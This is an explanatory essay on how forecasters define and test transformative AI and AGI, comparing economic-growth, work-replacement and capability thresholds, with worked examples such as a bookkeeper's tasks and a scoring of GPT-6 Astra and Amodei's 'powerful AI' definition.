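# Operational definitions of transformative AI in employment and capability forecasts

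## What the terms mean and why a forecast needs a test

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that has a very large effect on the economy or society. The best-known version of the idea compares that effect to the industrial revolution's. Economists, AI companies and professional forecasters publish forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive and how it will affect growth and jobs, but "very large" doesn't correspond to any particular statistic. An operational definition replaces the phrase with something observable, such as a growth rate or a score on a set of work tasks, so that people who disagree about a forecast can later agree on who was right.

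A dispute in September 2026 shows what happens without a test. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", AGI being short for artificial general intelligence. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Some of the strongest evidence for that view came from the non-profit ARC Prize, which builds game-like tests of how efficiently AI learns unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent under standard conditions and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's memory features switched on. With those features, it also needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize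 called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the test that even a top score would not prove AGI, and it added that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman and Huang had named no definition, test or threshold.

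Whether Astra's arrival means that *transformative* AI has arrived also depends on the definition. Someone who means "AI that could do a great deal of the economy's work" might say yes, while someone who means "AI that has changed the economy" has to say no, even if they agree about everything Astra can do. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, wrote in autumn 2026 that the abilities of AI agents had grown exponentially while the broader economy seemed "almost remarkably unchanged".

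People can use the same definition and still disagree about whether a model meets it. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the definition includes no procedure for deciding whether a model qualifies. At the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 met this definition. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra concluded that it did not, because the model could not yet do some useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit.

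### Four overlapping terms

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In 2016 he described it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is unclear what would count as comparable, and later authors have defined the threshold in incompatible ways. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) sets it at the point where AI replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) requires machines that can do every economically valuable task better than humans.

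Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean AI with a list of abilities, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The list includes proving unsolved theorems, which is purely a matter of ability, as well as ordering materials and directing experiments. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that the last two also depend on what people permit a system to do.

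Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest of the four terms. It usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, with the range and the standard of comparison left open. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, explains that this has become a practical problem because AI's abilities are very uneven. Years may separate the first definition to be met from the last, whereas AI would have met them all at about the same time if it had improved evenly. George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions.

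Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" to mean that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents the 2023 survey, in which the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047.

The same respondents put "full automation of labor" at 2116, 69 years later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the gap, but it does not fit the wording of the first survey in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines full automation as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. By that definition, both questions concern what machines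 could do, and the main difference is that one mentions tasks and the other occupations. This difference in wording seems to have moved the answer by decades, and a careful review still took the question about occupations to be partly about deployment.

### Tasks, occupations and the bookkeeper

Most attempts to measure AI's effect on work start from the task, meaning one type of work within an occupation. The tasks usually come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks that make them up. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that raters judge AI able to do or speed up. The rating does not separate automation, where AI does a task outright, from augmentation, where AI helps a person do it, although the difference matters to workers. It also measures only feasibility (whether AI could do the task), not adoption (whether people use it for that task).

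A bookkeeper's week shows how these units work. The list below is simplified and the hours are illustrative.

| Task | Hours a week | AI can do it outright |
|---|---|---|
| Enter transactions in the ledger | 8 | Yes |
| Match the ledger to bank statements | 6 | Yes |
| Prepare and send invoices | 4 | Yes |
| Calculate the payroll | 4 | Yes |
| Track down the cause of entries that do not match | 6 | No |
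| Explain the accounts to the owner | 5 | No |
| Press customers for late payments | 4 | No |
| Assemble records and answer an auditor's questions | 3 | No |

AI can do four of the eight tasks, so exposure is 50 percent if every task counts equally. Those four tasks fill 22 of the 40 hours, so exposure is 55 percent if tasks are weighted by hours. Suppose a firm has ten bookkeepers, each working full time on one client's books. The firm hands the four tasks to AI, but somebody must spend four hours a week per client checking the output. Each set of books then needs 18 + 4 = 22 hours of human work a week.

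What happens to the ten jobs depends on how many sets of books customers want. In general:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = (human hours per unit after ÷ before) × (units sold after ÷ before)

With ten clients as before, the ratio is 22/40, and the firm needs 5.5 bookkeepers. But bookkeeping has become cheaper, and small businesses that used to keep their own accounts may start to pay for it. If the firm gains eight clients, it needs 18 × 22 = 396 hours, which is almost the original ten full-time jobs. If it gains more than eight, it needs to hire. These figures also depend on the firm being able to pool the leftover hours. A business with a single bookkeeper cannot as easily cut the job to 0.55 of full time, and may keep the bookkeeper and add other duties.

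Automating a task can leave demand for workers intact or eliminate jobs. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 approved AI imaging products, yet the United States is short of radiologists. Hinton was largely right about the task, but radiologists also check findings against a patient's history, decide what is urgent and sign the report, and an ageing population needs more scans. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) gives a stylised example of the opposite case, in which a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. Three jobs are lost because automatic checkout does not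 lead shoppers to buy more groceries.

### From capability to employment

The bookkeeper's case has four steps. AI becomes able to do certain tasks (capability), firms start using it for those tasks (adoption), each hour of human work produces more (productivity), and employers need fewer or more people (employment). The effect can shrink or reverse at any step.

The calculations above assumed that the firm adopted AI at once. Suppose instead that half of a country's bookkeeping has moved to AI after some years. The average set of books then takes (40 + 22) ÷ 2 = 31 hours, a saving of 22.5 percent. If lower prices bring in 20 percent more work, total hours come to 0.775 × 1.2 = 0.93 of their old level, so employment has fallen by 7 percent even though AI can do half the tasks.

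Sources disagree about how long adoption takes. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy because firms had to reorganise around them, and that the same will be true of AI. Chicago Booth Review cites research showing that people have taken up generative AI faster than any other technology with comparable modern data, including the personal computer. These claims are compatible, because an employee who opens a chatbot counts as a user long before the employer has reorganised any work.

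For the economy as a whole, the standard measure at the third link is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they estimate its growth by subtracting the part of output growth that extra labour and capital explain. If output grows by 2.5 percent, hours worked by 0.5 percent and capital by 2.5 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of income, then inputs explain 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.3 points, and TFP growth is the remaining 1.2. A boom in building data centres can therefore raise output growth without changing TFP growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* puts average US TFP growth after the Second World War at around 2 percent a year, and the gain from the computer boom of the late 1990s at 0.6 points.

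Two measures can show how AI affects workers. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 percent in the United States in 2025. A bookkeeper who loses a job still counts as a participant until she stops looking for another. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers, and it can fall even if everyone stays employed. Restrepo (2025) models an extreme case in which computers can perform all economically valuable work. In that model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person, output keeps growing as computing power expands, and the labour share falls towards zero. Imas expects AI's impact to appear in wages before it appears in employment, in which case job counts would be a late indicator.

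A definition of transformative AI can sit at any link in the chain from capability through adoption to economic effects. High-level machine intelligence is defined by capability, while a rule that AI must replace humans in half of useful work requires adoption. The evaluation group METR lists definitions further along, including world economic growth of 10 percent a year, and a fall in the labour share could also serve. A forecaster who wrote in 2024 that AI would "transform bookkeeping by 2027" could be right about capability but wrong about the economic effects. Laboratories can test the early links soon, but a bookkeeper can learn little from the results about next year's job. The late links measure what most people care about, but causes other than AI also affect them. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that very rapid AI progress would bring US labour force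 participation down to 55 percent by 2050, and attributed only about half of that fall to AI.

### Technologists and economists

The choice of link matters because the two professions that make the most forecasts about AI tend to look at different ends of the chain. Robusto (2025), in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect*, describes AI developers who expect systems that outperform humans at virtually all tasks as early as 2027, and economists who expect manageable labour-market changes because earlier technologies brought nothing worse. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of growth forecasts largely to disagreement about capability, since AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not.

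The survey evidence fits that explanation poorly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 69 economists and 52 AI experts, among others, about three scenarios for 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Economists gave these two scenarios a combined probability of 61 percent, and AI experts gave them 62 percent, though the groups could have divided that probability differently between the two. Yet the economists expected growth and participation to stay near their historical trends. Their written reasons concern the later links: slow and uneven adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population.

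More surprisingly, the typical AI expert agreed with them. The abstract of the underlying working paper, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that the median respondent in every group, including employees of AI companies, expected US output to grow by 2.5 percent a year. The best-known figures therefore disagree much more than the professions do. Tawil also groups people across professions. The economist Anton Korinek is with Amodei among those who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are with the economist Daron Acemoglu among those who expect several decades of gradual change. According to Tawil, the camps disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread, and how strongly it will create new work.

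Agreement on capability would do little to narrow the second of those disputes. When economists in the survey assumed the rapid scenario, their median growth forecast rose only to 3.5 percent a year. Their 80 percent range for 2050 ran from 1 percent, slower than today, to 7 percent, a rate the United States has not sustained in modern peacetime.

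## Choosing what the definition measures

A forecaster can define transformative AI by what happens to the economy, by how much human work AI could take over, or by what the AI is able to do. The original definition drew on all three. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, began with the comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He conceded that it left a great deal to judgment, and added a longer version that AI could satisfy in any of these ways:

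- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that later gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on that scale.
- AI systems could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of such a transition.

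Karnofsky's two definitions could be met at very different times. Engineers could establish that AI can do most jobs by testing it on job tasks, before anyone loses work. Working out what caused a historical transition takes much longer, and historians still argue about the causes of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, but when that period ends in 2036, people could still disagree about whether it has arrived, depending on which definition they use.

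### Economic change

The best reason to measure AI's economic effects is that most people's hopes and worries about AI concern the economy. Measuring these effects also lets forecasters avoid defining intelligence. Karnofsky wanted his term to cover AI that lacks many human abilities but speeds up science enough to transform the world, and growth figures would reflect the effects of such an AI despite those gaps. Statistical agencies, which have no AI products to promote, already publish these figures.

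Luke Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people misunderstood how large a change Karnofsky had in mind, perhaps because commentators so often announce a "fourth industrial revolution" of a much smaller kind. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. For this reason, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* proposes three levels of transformation and keeps the unqualified term "transformative" for practically irreversible change across all of society. Economists still compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. Forbes (2026) covered a statement, organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and others, that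 warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in far less time.

A growth threshold makes the comparison numerical. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) mentions a proposed threshold of 30 percent annual growth in real output, about ten times the industrial-age average. Output would double every 2.6 years at that rate, compared with every 23 years at 3 percent. METR traces a threshold of 10 percent world growth to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, at which output would double in a little over seven years. Both thresholds are very demanding. Even the extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32 percent higher by 2030, an increase that 30 percent annual growth would produce in about 13 months.

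*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), the later version of the economists' agenda, uses productivity as its measure. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, it defines transformative AI as AI that increases growth in total factor productivity (TFP) "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". If the average is around 2 percent a year, the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for the post-war United States, and the phrase means a multiple of that average, the threshold is between 6 and 10 percent a year. TFP has an advantage over output as a measure because a data-centre boom need not raise it. A brief rise would still be weak evidence of transformative AI, since measured TFP usually jumps when an economy comes out of recession and idle factories restart.

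The main drawback is the delay. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) were already asking why productivity statistics were weak when the technology was astonishing. One explanation is the productivity J-curve, which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) attributes to large investments in reorganisation that statistics do not capture at first. Suppose a firm of 100 people produces 100 units a day, then assigns ten people to redesign its work around AI. Output drops to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though those ten people are building something valuable. If the redesign works and the same 100 people later produce 130 units, the statistics show a sudden jump from work that began years earlier. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka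 (2026) think the J-curve helps explain why AI's economic effects have so far disappointed outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing.

Growth might also never reach the threshold, however good AI becomes. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe work by the economist Ben Jones in which physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation even when AI intelligence is unlimited. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey seem to expect something similar. They forecast 3.5 percent growth under rapid AI progress, which is too low for the AI in that scenario to count as transformative under any threshold above. A growth threshold suits someone who wants to know whether growth will explode, but not someone deciding whether to train as an accountant.

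Growth figures miss some of AI's effects and include the effects of other things. Research by Coyle and Poquiz, which Agrawal and colleagues also summarise, finds that GDP leaves out free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. RAND notes that labour productivity rises when the workforce shifts towards more experienced people, even if nothing else changes. AI could cause that shift by leading firms to dismiss junior staff. If a firm employs ten juniors who each produce $40 of output an hour and ten seniors who each produce $80, the average is $60. Dismissing five juniors raises it to about $67. Measured productivity rises 11 percent, although nobody has become more productive and the firm produces less. A careful TFP estimate corrects for experience, but that correction is also an estimate.

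So an agency can verify that growth crossed a threshold, but not that AI caused it. One economic test avoids growth statistics. METR mentions a definition, which press reports attribute to Microsoft and OpenAI, of AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in profits. Any auditor could check those profits, but they would be weak evidence of what the AI can do, since a company can also earn profits by selling advertisements.

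### Work replaced

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the proposal. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. That fraction is the test's main strength. Forecasters can track a rise from 10 to 20 percent, for example, long before AI passes the test, and workers can ask whether machines can do their own jobs.

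Replacement also matters to economists because growth depends on whether people remain a bottleneck. Growiec and colleagues give an example in which total cognitive work, S, combines human work, H, with AI work, A:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human work, and ω measures how easily AI can replace people. When ω is negative, a task needs both human and AI work. The model counts AI as transformative once ω is positive for all essential tasks, so that AI could do them alone. Suppose β = 0.5 and there is one unit of human work. With ω = −1, raising AI work from 10 units to 100 increases S from 1.82 to 1.98, and S stays below 2 however much AI work is added. With ω = 1, the same change increases S from 5.5 to 50.5. Replacing nearly all human work can therefore affect output far less than replacing all of it.

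Most replacement definitions don't require AI to replace humans at all work, and small differences in what they count matter a lot. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. RAND Europe (2025) defines it as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful *cognitive* work, which excludes manual work and includes systems that only equal human performance. High-level machine intelligence, by contrast, covers every task.

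"Most" is ambiguous even when everybody agrees on the list of jobs. Karnofsky's version allows either most jobs or most wages, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose that 40 percent of the world's workers have desk jobs and earn twice as much as everyone else. Their share of wages is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57 percent. An AI that could do every desk job and nothing else would meet the wage threshold but not the job threshold.

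Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, cites Sarma and colleagues for a stricter threshold that is common in forecasting and risk work. It requires that AI could automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. This threshold counts roles rather than tasks. If 100 roles each consist of ten tasks, an AI that can do nine tasks in every role can do 90 percent of the tasks but cannot fully automate any of the roles. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, starts from a remark that Dario Amodei made in May 2026: "If you automate 90 percent of the job, then everyone does the 10 percent". Gans gives the example of a lawyer who keeps her job and provides a better service by using the hours she once spent on routine documents to understand what the client wants.

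The definition would fail without the date in "2025 roles". The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a threshold of 80 percent of tasks across 80 percent of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out in their 2024 draft that people stop doing the tasks that machines take over, so the list of tasks keeps changing. Machines have probably already automated more than 80 percent of what people did for work in 1800. Without a date, a forecaster could argue that transformative AI arrived with the tractor, or that it will never arrive because people will always have some work to do. Fixing the year solves this, but the list becomes outdated. In 2040, AI might be able to do 90 percent of 2025's roles when a large part of the workforce has moved to roles that nobody had in 2025.

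A deeper problem with replacement measures is that they mix ability with cost and law. Karnofsky's version requires AI to work for about what a person would cost. If a task costs $60 in computing and a worker does it for $50, the AI doesn't qualify. If the price of computing then falls by a fifth, the same AI qualifies at $48, though its abilities haven't changed. Legal requirements can also affect the result. A hospital may need a licensed radiologist to sign a report. Someone applying the definition strictly could say that AI cannot do the radiologist's job until the law lets it sign, while a more lenient assessor would consider only the reading of the scan. Forecasters who specify feasibility are trying to remove these complications, but someone still has to decide whether signing the report is part of the job.

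Replacement could be detected as soon as someone runs the tests if the definition measures feasibility, but it could take decades if the definition measures adoption. Verifying either is hard because it requires trials in hundreds of occupations, with judges who know each one.

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI is an instructive attempt to settle who decides whether AGI has arrived. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until then. According to Aguilera Briones, public accounts indicate that OpenAI was originally entitled to make the initial determination. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. In April 2026 they made the licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. They didn't say why, but both had good lawyers and a lot of money at stake, and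 within six months of creating the panel they had made much less depend on its verdict.

### Abilities

An ability measure can produce a result within days of a model's release, much sooner than any other kind of definition, and anyone with access to the model and the test can repeat it. Amodei's "powerful AI" is one definition based on ability, and several others are meant to be more systematic.

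Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can perform. The performance levels are Emerging, Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert (90th percentile), Virtuoso (99th percentile) and Superhuman. A chess program can be Superhuman but narrow. Autonomy has a separate scale, so a system that needs constant prompting can still rank highly for performance. The paper placed the language models of its time at Emerging AGI, below the Competent level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI. It lists requirements for tests but doesn't include any, so other people would have to build them.

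In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed a definition that comes with a battery of tests. They defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult across the ten domains of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' standard model of human cognitive abilities. Good scores in nine domains do not make up for a bad one in the tenth. The models they tested had a "jagged" profile, strong in areas that draw on knowledge and critically weak in others, above all in storing long-term memories. Brynjolfsson, one of the co-authors, has also put his name to a definition based on productivity growth. The two definitions are compatible because they serve different purposes.

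Psychologists have spent a century checking that these tests measure something useful in people. Aguilera Briones notes that this work doesn't automatically carry over to machines. A person who can repeat a long list of numbers probably has a good working memory, which helps with many other things, but the same ability in a computer shows very little about what else it can do.

Two of DeepMind's founders have set very different thresholds for AGI. One of them, Shane Legg, uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. Because the comparison is with an ordinary person, the natural way to check a claim that a system qualifies is to let sceptics search for an ordinary mental task it fails. If they find one, the system doesn't meet the definition, but if they find none, the result is harder to interpret because they may not have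 searched for long enough.

Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Physicists could recognise a correct answer at once. It would be harder to prove that the training data contained nothing written after 1911, and only the developer would be in a position to know. The test also can't be run on ordinary commercial models, since all of them have been trained on text about Einstein's work. It is an excellent measure of scientific originality, but it has little bearing on employment, because almost no workers could pass it either.

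Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the use of benchmarks to anticipate job automation "fundamentally flawed", and gives as its example a test made up of realistic job tasks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, go further and call the exact threshold of human parity "economically and philosophically moot". They argue that the cost of checking AI's work is what limits its use. They observe that the first AI products to catch on were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. Suppose instead that a lawyer takes four hours to write a contract, and three hours to check one that AI has written in a minute. AI saves her about an hour. A better model whose contracts still need a full check would also save her about an hour, even if its benchmark scores were twice as high.

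Catalini and colleagues probably overstate the case, because a model that makes fewer mistakes should eventually need less checking. But people have to learn to trust it first, which takes time and evidence from actual use that an ability score can't provide.

### How one framework scores the definitions

Aguilera Briones's comparison of AGI definitions may be the most systematic so far, and is at least the most explicit about its rules. It sorts the definitions into five families and scores one example from each as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether independent judges could agree on the result, and whether the definition requires breadth, specifies the role of autonomy, specifies whom to compare the AI with, and keeps the same meaning over time.

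| Definition scored | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison group | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric definition | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

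A sixth position, that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable, scores low on testability and gets no other scores. The framework also records who wrote each definition, who profits from a verdict and who may change the rules, but does not score these.

Aguilera Briones then tested the common claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the loosest definition, in the top row, could support the claim. Levels of AGI, the psychometric definition and the skill-learning definition did not, and the charter's definition could not settle it without evidence that AI could replace workers. The phrase "well-educated adult" comes from the psychometric definition, where it means parity in all ten domains, but here it is applied only to tasks the claimant chooses.

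That diagnosis is convincing and doesn't depend on the scores, which deserve more caution. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, did the scoring and ran the demonstration, and that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same scores. The definition in the top row, which scores worst, is the author's reconstruction of a popular argument, and no researcher proposed it in those words.

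The comparison has two further limits for anyone forecasting growth or jobs. It covers only definitions of AGI, so it leaves out thresholds for growth or TFP. It also judges each definition as a public standard for declaring that AGI has arrived, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a forecaster would instead want a measure tied to a trend that people can track. For that purpose, Nilsson's fraction of jobs might do well, while Hassabis's test, which a system either passes or fails, would do badly.

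The demonstration also relied on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in ARC Prize's competition solved only 24 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's private test set, puzzles that people find easy. That score was the main reason the claim failed under the skill-learning definition, and it is now out of date.

### GPT-6 Astra by all three measures

GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted the argument of September 2026, gets a different answer from each kind of definition.

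| What the definition measures | Threshold | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Economic change | World output growth of 10 percent, or TFP growth at three to five times its average | No |
| Work replaced | More than 90 percent of 2025 roles, on a feasibility basis | No |
| Work replaced | Most economically useful cognitive work | Open |
| Abilities | Learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people | Yes on most levels, with memory features on |
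| Abilities | Matching a well-educated adult in all ten domains | Depends on what counts as memory |
| Abilities | Deriving general relativity from what people knew in 1911 | Does not apply |

The verdict on economic change is the firmest but the least informative. Growiec and colleagues, writing in the month of Astra's release, cite several papers that class existing models as AGI, then state that a transformation like the industrial revolution has not yet happened. Both statements can be true, because Astra came out in September, and even a perfect model released then could hardly have changed that year's productivity statistics.

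Astra fails the 90 percent threshold because it is software, and far more than a tenth of the jobs of 2025 involved physical work such as farming, building, driving or nursing. The question is much harder to answer if it is restricted to cognitive work. Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games is evidence of a general ability that many jobs use, but the games are not a sample of the tasks in any job. Answering the question would require trials on actual work, with a rule for how much human checking the AI may have before it stops counting as a replacement.

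Definitions based on ability also give conflicting results. With OpenAI's memory features switched on, Astra comes close to satisfying a definition based on efficient learning. Its result under the psychometric definition depends on whether those features count as part of the model. Long-term memory storage was the outstanding weakness of the models that Hendrycks and his co-authors examined in 2025, and Astra did much better at ARC Prize's games once it could use a memory system. That weakness may be gone if the memory system counts, but it may well remain if the test covers only the model itself. Employers won't care about the difference, because they buy the model and its memory system together, but a forecaster who wrote "an AI system" in 2025 without saying what it included now has two defensible answers.

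## Wording the threshold so that it can be judged

After choosing whether to measure growth, work or ability, a forecaster still has to write most of the definition. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 edition with nine predictions for the next 12 months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this prediction came without a definition and contrasts it with the wording that the Forecasting Research Institute uses for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and accurate forecasters whom it surveys repeatedly. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10 percent of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what people would cost.

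Benaich grades his own predictions, and he counts one with several conditions as right only if all of them come true. Of the ten he made in 2025, he judged two right, five partly right and three wrong, a success rate of 20 percent. Counting the partly right predictions as successes would have raised it to 70 percent.

### What the question writer has to fix

Suppose a forecaster writes that "AI will be able to do bookkeeping by 2028". The sentence leaves eight things open.

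| Choice | What the sentence leaves open | A version that somebody could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and their date | What bookkeeping includes | The eight tasks in a 2025 job description |
| Comparison group | Whom the AI has to match | The median of 20 bookkeepers with three years' experience |
| Success rate | How often it has to succeed | Accountants accept a month's accounts for 90 of 100 firms |
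| Cost | What it may charge | No more than the bookkeepers, with computing and checking included |
| Human help | What people may do for it | Each firm's owner may spend 15 minutes answering questions |
| Feasibility or adoption | Whether anyone has to use it | A successful trial is enough |
| Deadline | Whether 2028 itself counts | The trial ends by 31 December 2027 |
| Judge | Who decides | Three accountants, chosen beforehand, who don't know which accounts are the AI's |

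Small differences in these choices can change whether an AI meets the threshold. A month's accounts might take 20 steps. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time gets all 20 right only 82 percent of the time (0.99^20), so it passes a 90 percent threshold for steps but fails the same threshold for whole sets of accounts. If accountants accept 82 of 100 sets from the AI, 80 from the median bookkeeper and 95 from a bookkeeper in the top tenth, the AI beats the median but falls short of the top tenth, which is LEAP's comparison group.

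The cost ceiling matters just as much. LEAP allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a human, so an AI that charges $200 for work that a bookkeeper does for $50 is within the limit, although no firm would buy it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, instead required AI to be as cheap and as reliable as people are today in its survey of economists.

Human help is the easiest of the eight items to overlook. An AI that succeeds on half its attempts has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But that figure leaves out the work of picking out the successful attempt, which may require a person who could have done the task.

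A question also needs a rule for what happens if the judge or the data becomes unavailable. One of the institute's questions, about the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, depends on a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If the bank's researchers do not repeat the study, the institute will appoint experts to find a substitute. Respondents to the questions on growth are told to enter minus 100 percent if human economic activity ceases. Despite these precautions, the question on wealth asked about the richest individuals when the researchers meant households.

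### "Powerful AI", clause by clause

Dario Amodei's definition of powerful AI suits this treatment because it is detailed, influential and comes with a rough date. His *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats it in full from an earlier essay. The definition lists properties that a single AI model would have, which the table gives in shortened form.

| Clause | Testable as written? | What is missing |
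|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | No | A list of fields and a measure of "smarter" |
| Can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult codebases | Partly | Which theorems, and who judges the novels |
| Has every interface that a person working remotely has | Yes | Nothing important |
| Does anything those interfaces allow, better than the most capable humans | No | A finite set of tasks |
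| Completes tasks of hours, days or weeks by itself, asking for clarification as necessary | Partly | A success rate, a limit on questions, and whose hours count |
| Controls existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment | Yes, by demonstration | Which equipment, and how well |
| Can run as millions of copies on the resources that trained it | Yes, by the developer | Figures that outsiders can check |
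| Works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly | The tasks on which to time it |
| Has copies that can work separately or cooperate as people would | Partly | A project for them to cooperate on |

Amodei compares AI with Nobel Prize winners in biology, programming, maths, engineering, writing "etc.", but there is no Nobel Prize for programming, maths or engineering. His example of proving unsolved theorems is much easier to judge, since mathematicians can check a proof. But one obscure theorem would satisfy it, and AI has already proved theorems that people had not.

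No trial could confirm the clause about doing *any* remote task better than the best humans, and a single task on which some expert still beats the AI would refute it.

The clause about powerful AI doing tasks that take weeks is also ambiguous, because the weeks could be the AI's or a person's. At 10 to 100 times human speed, a person's 40-hour week of work would take the AI between 24 minutes and four hours. A task that keeps the AI busy for a week would take a person between ten weeks and about two years. The speed is uncertain too, because later in the essay Amodei writes of AI operating "hundreds of times faster than humans", and then of ten AI actions for each human one.

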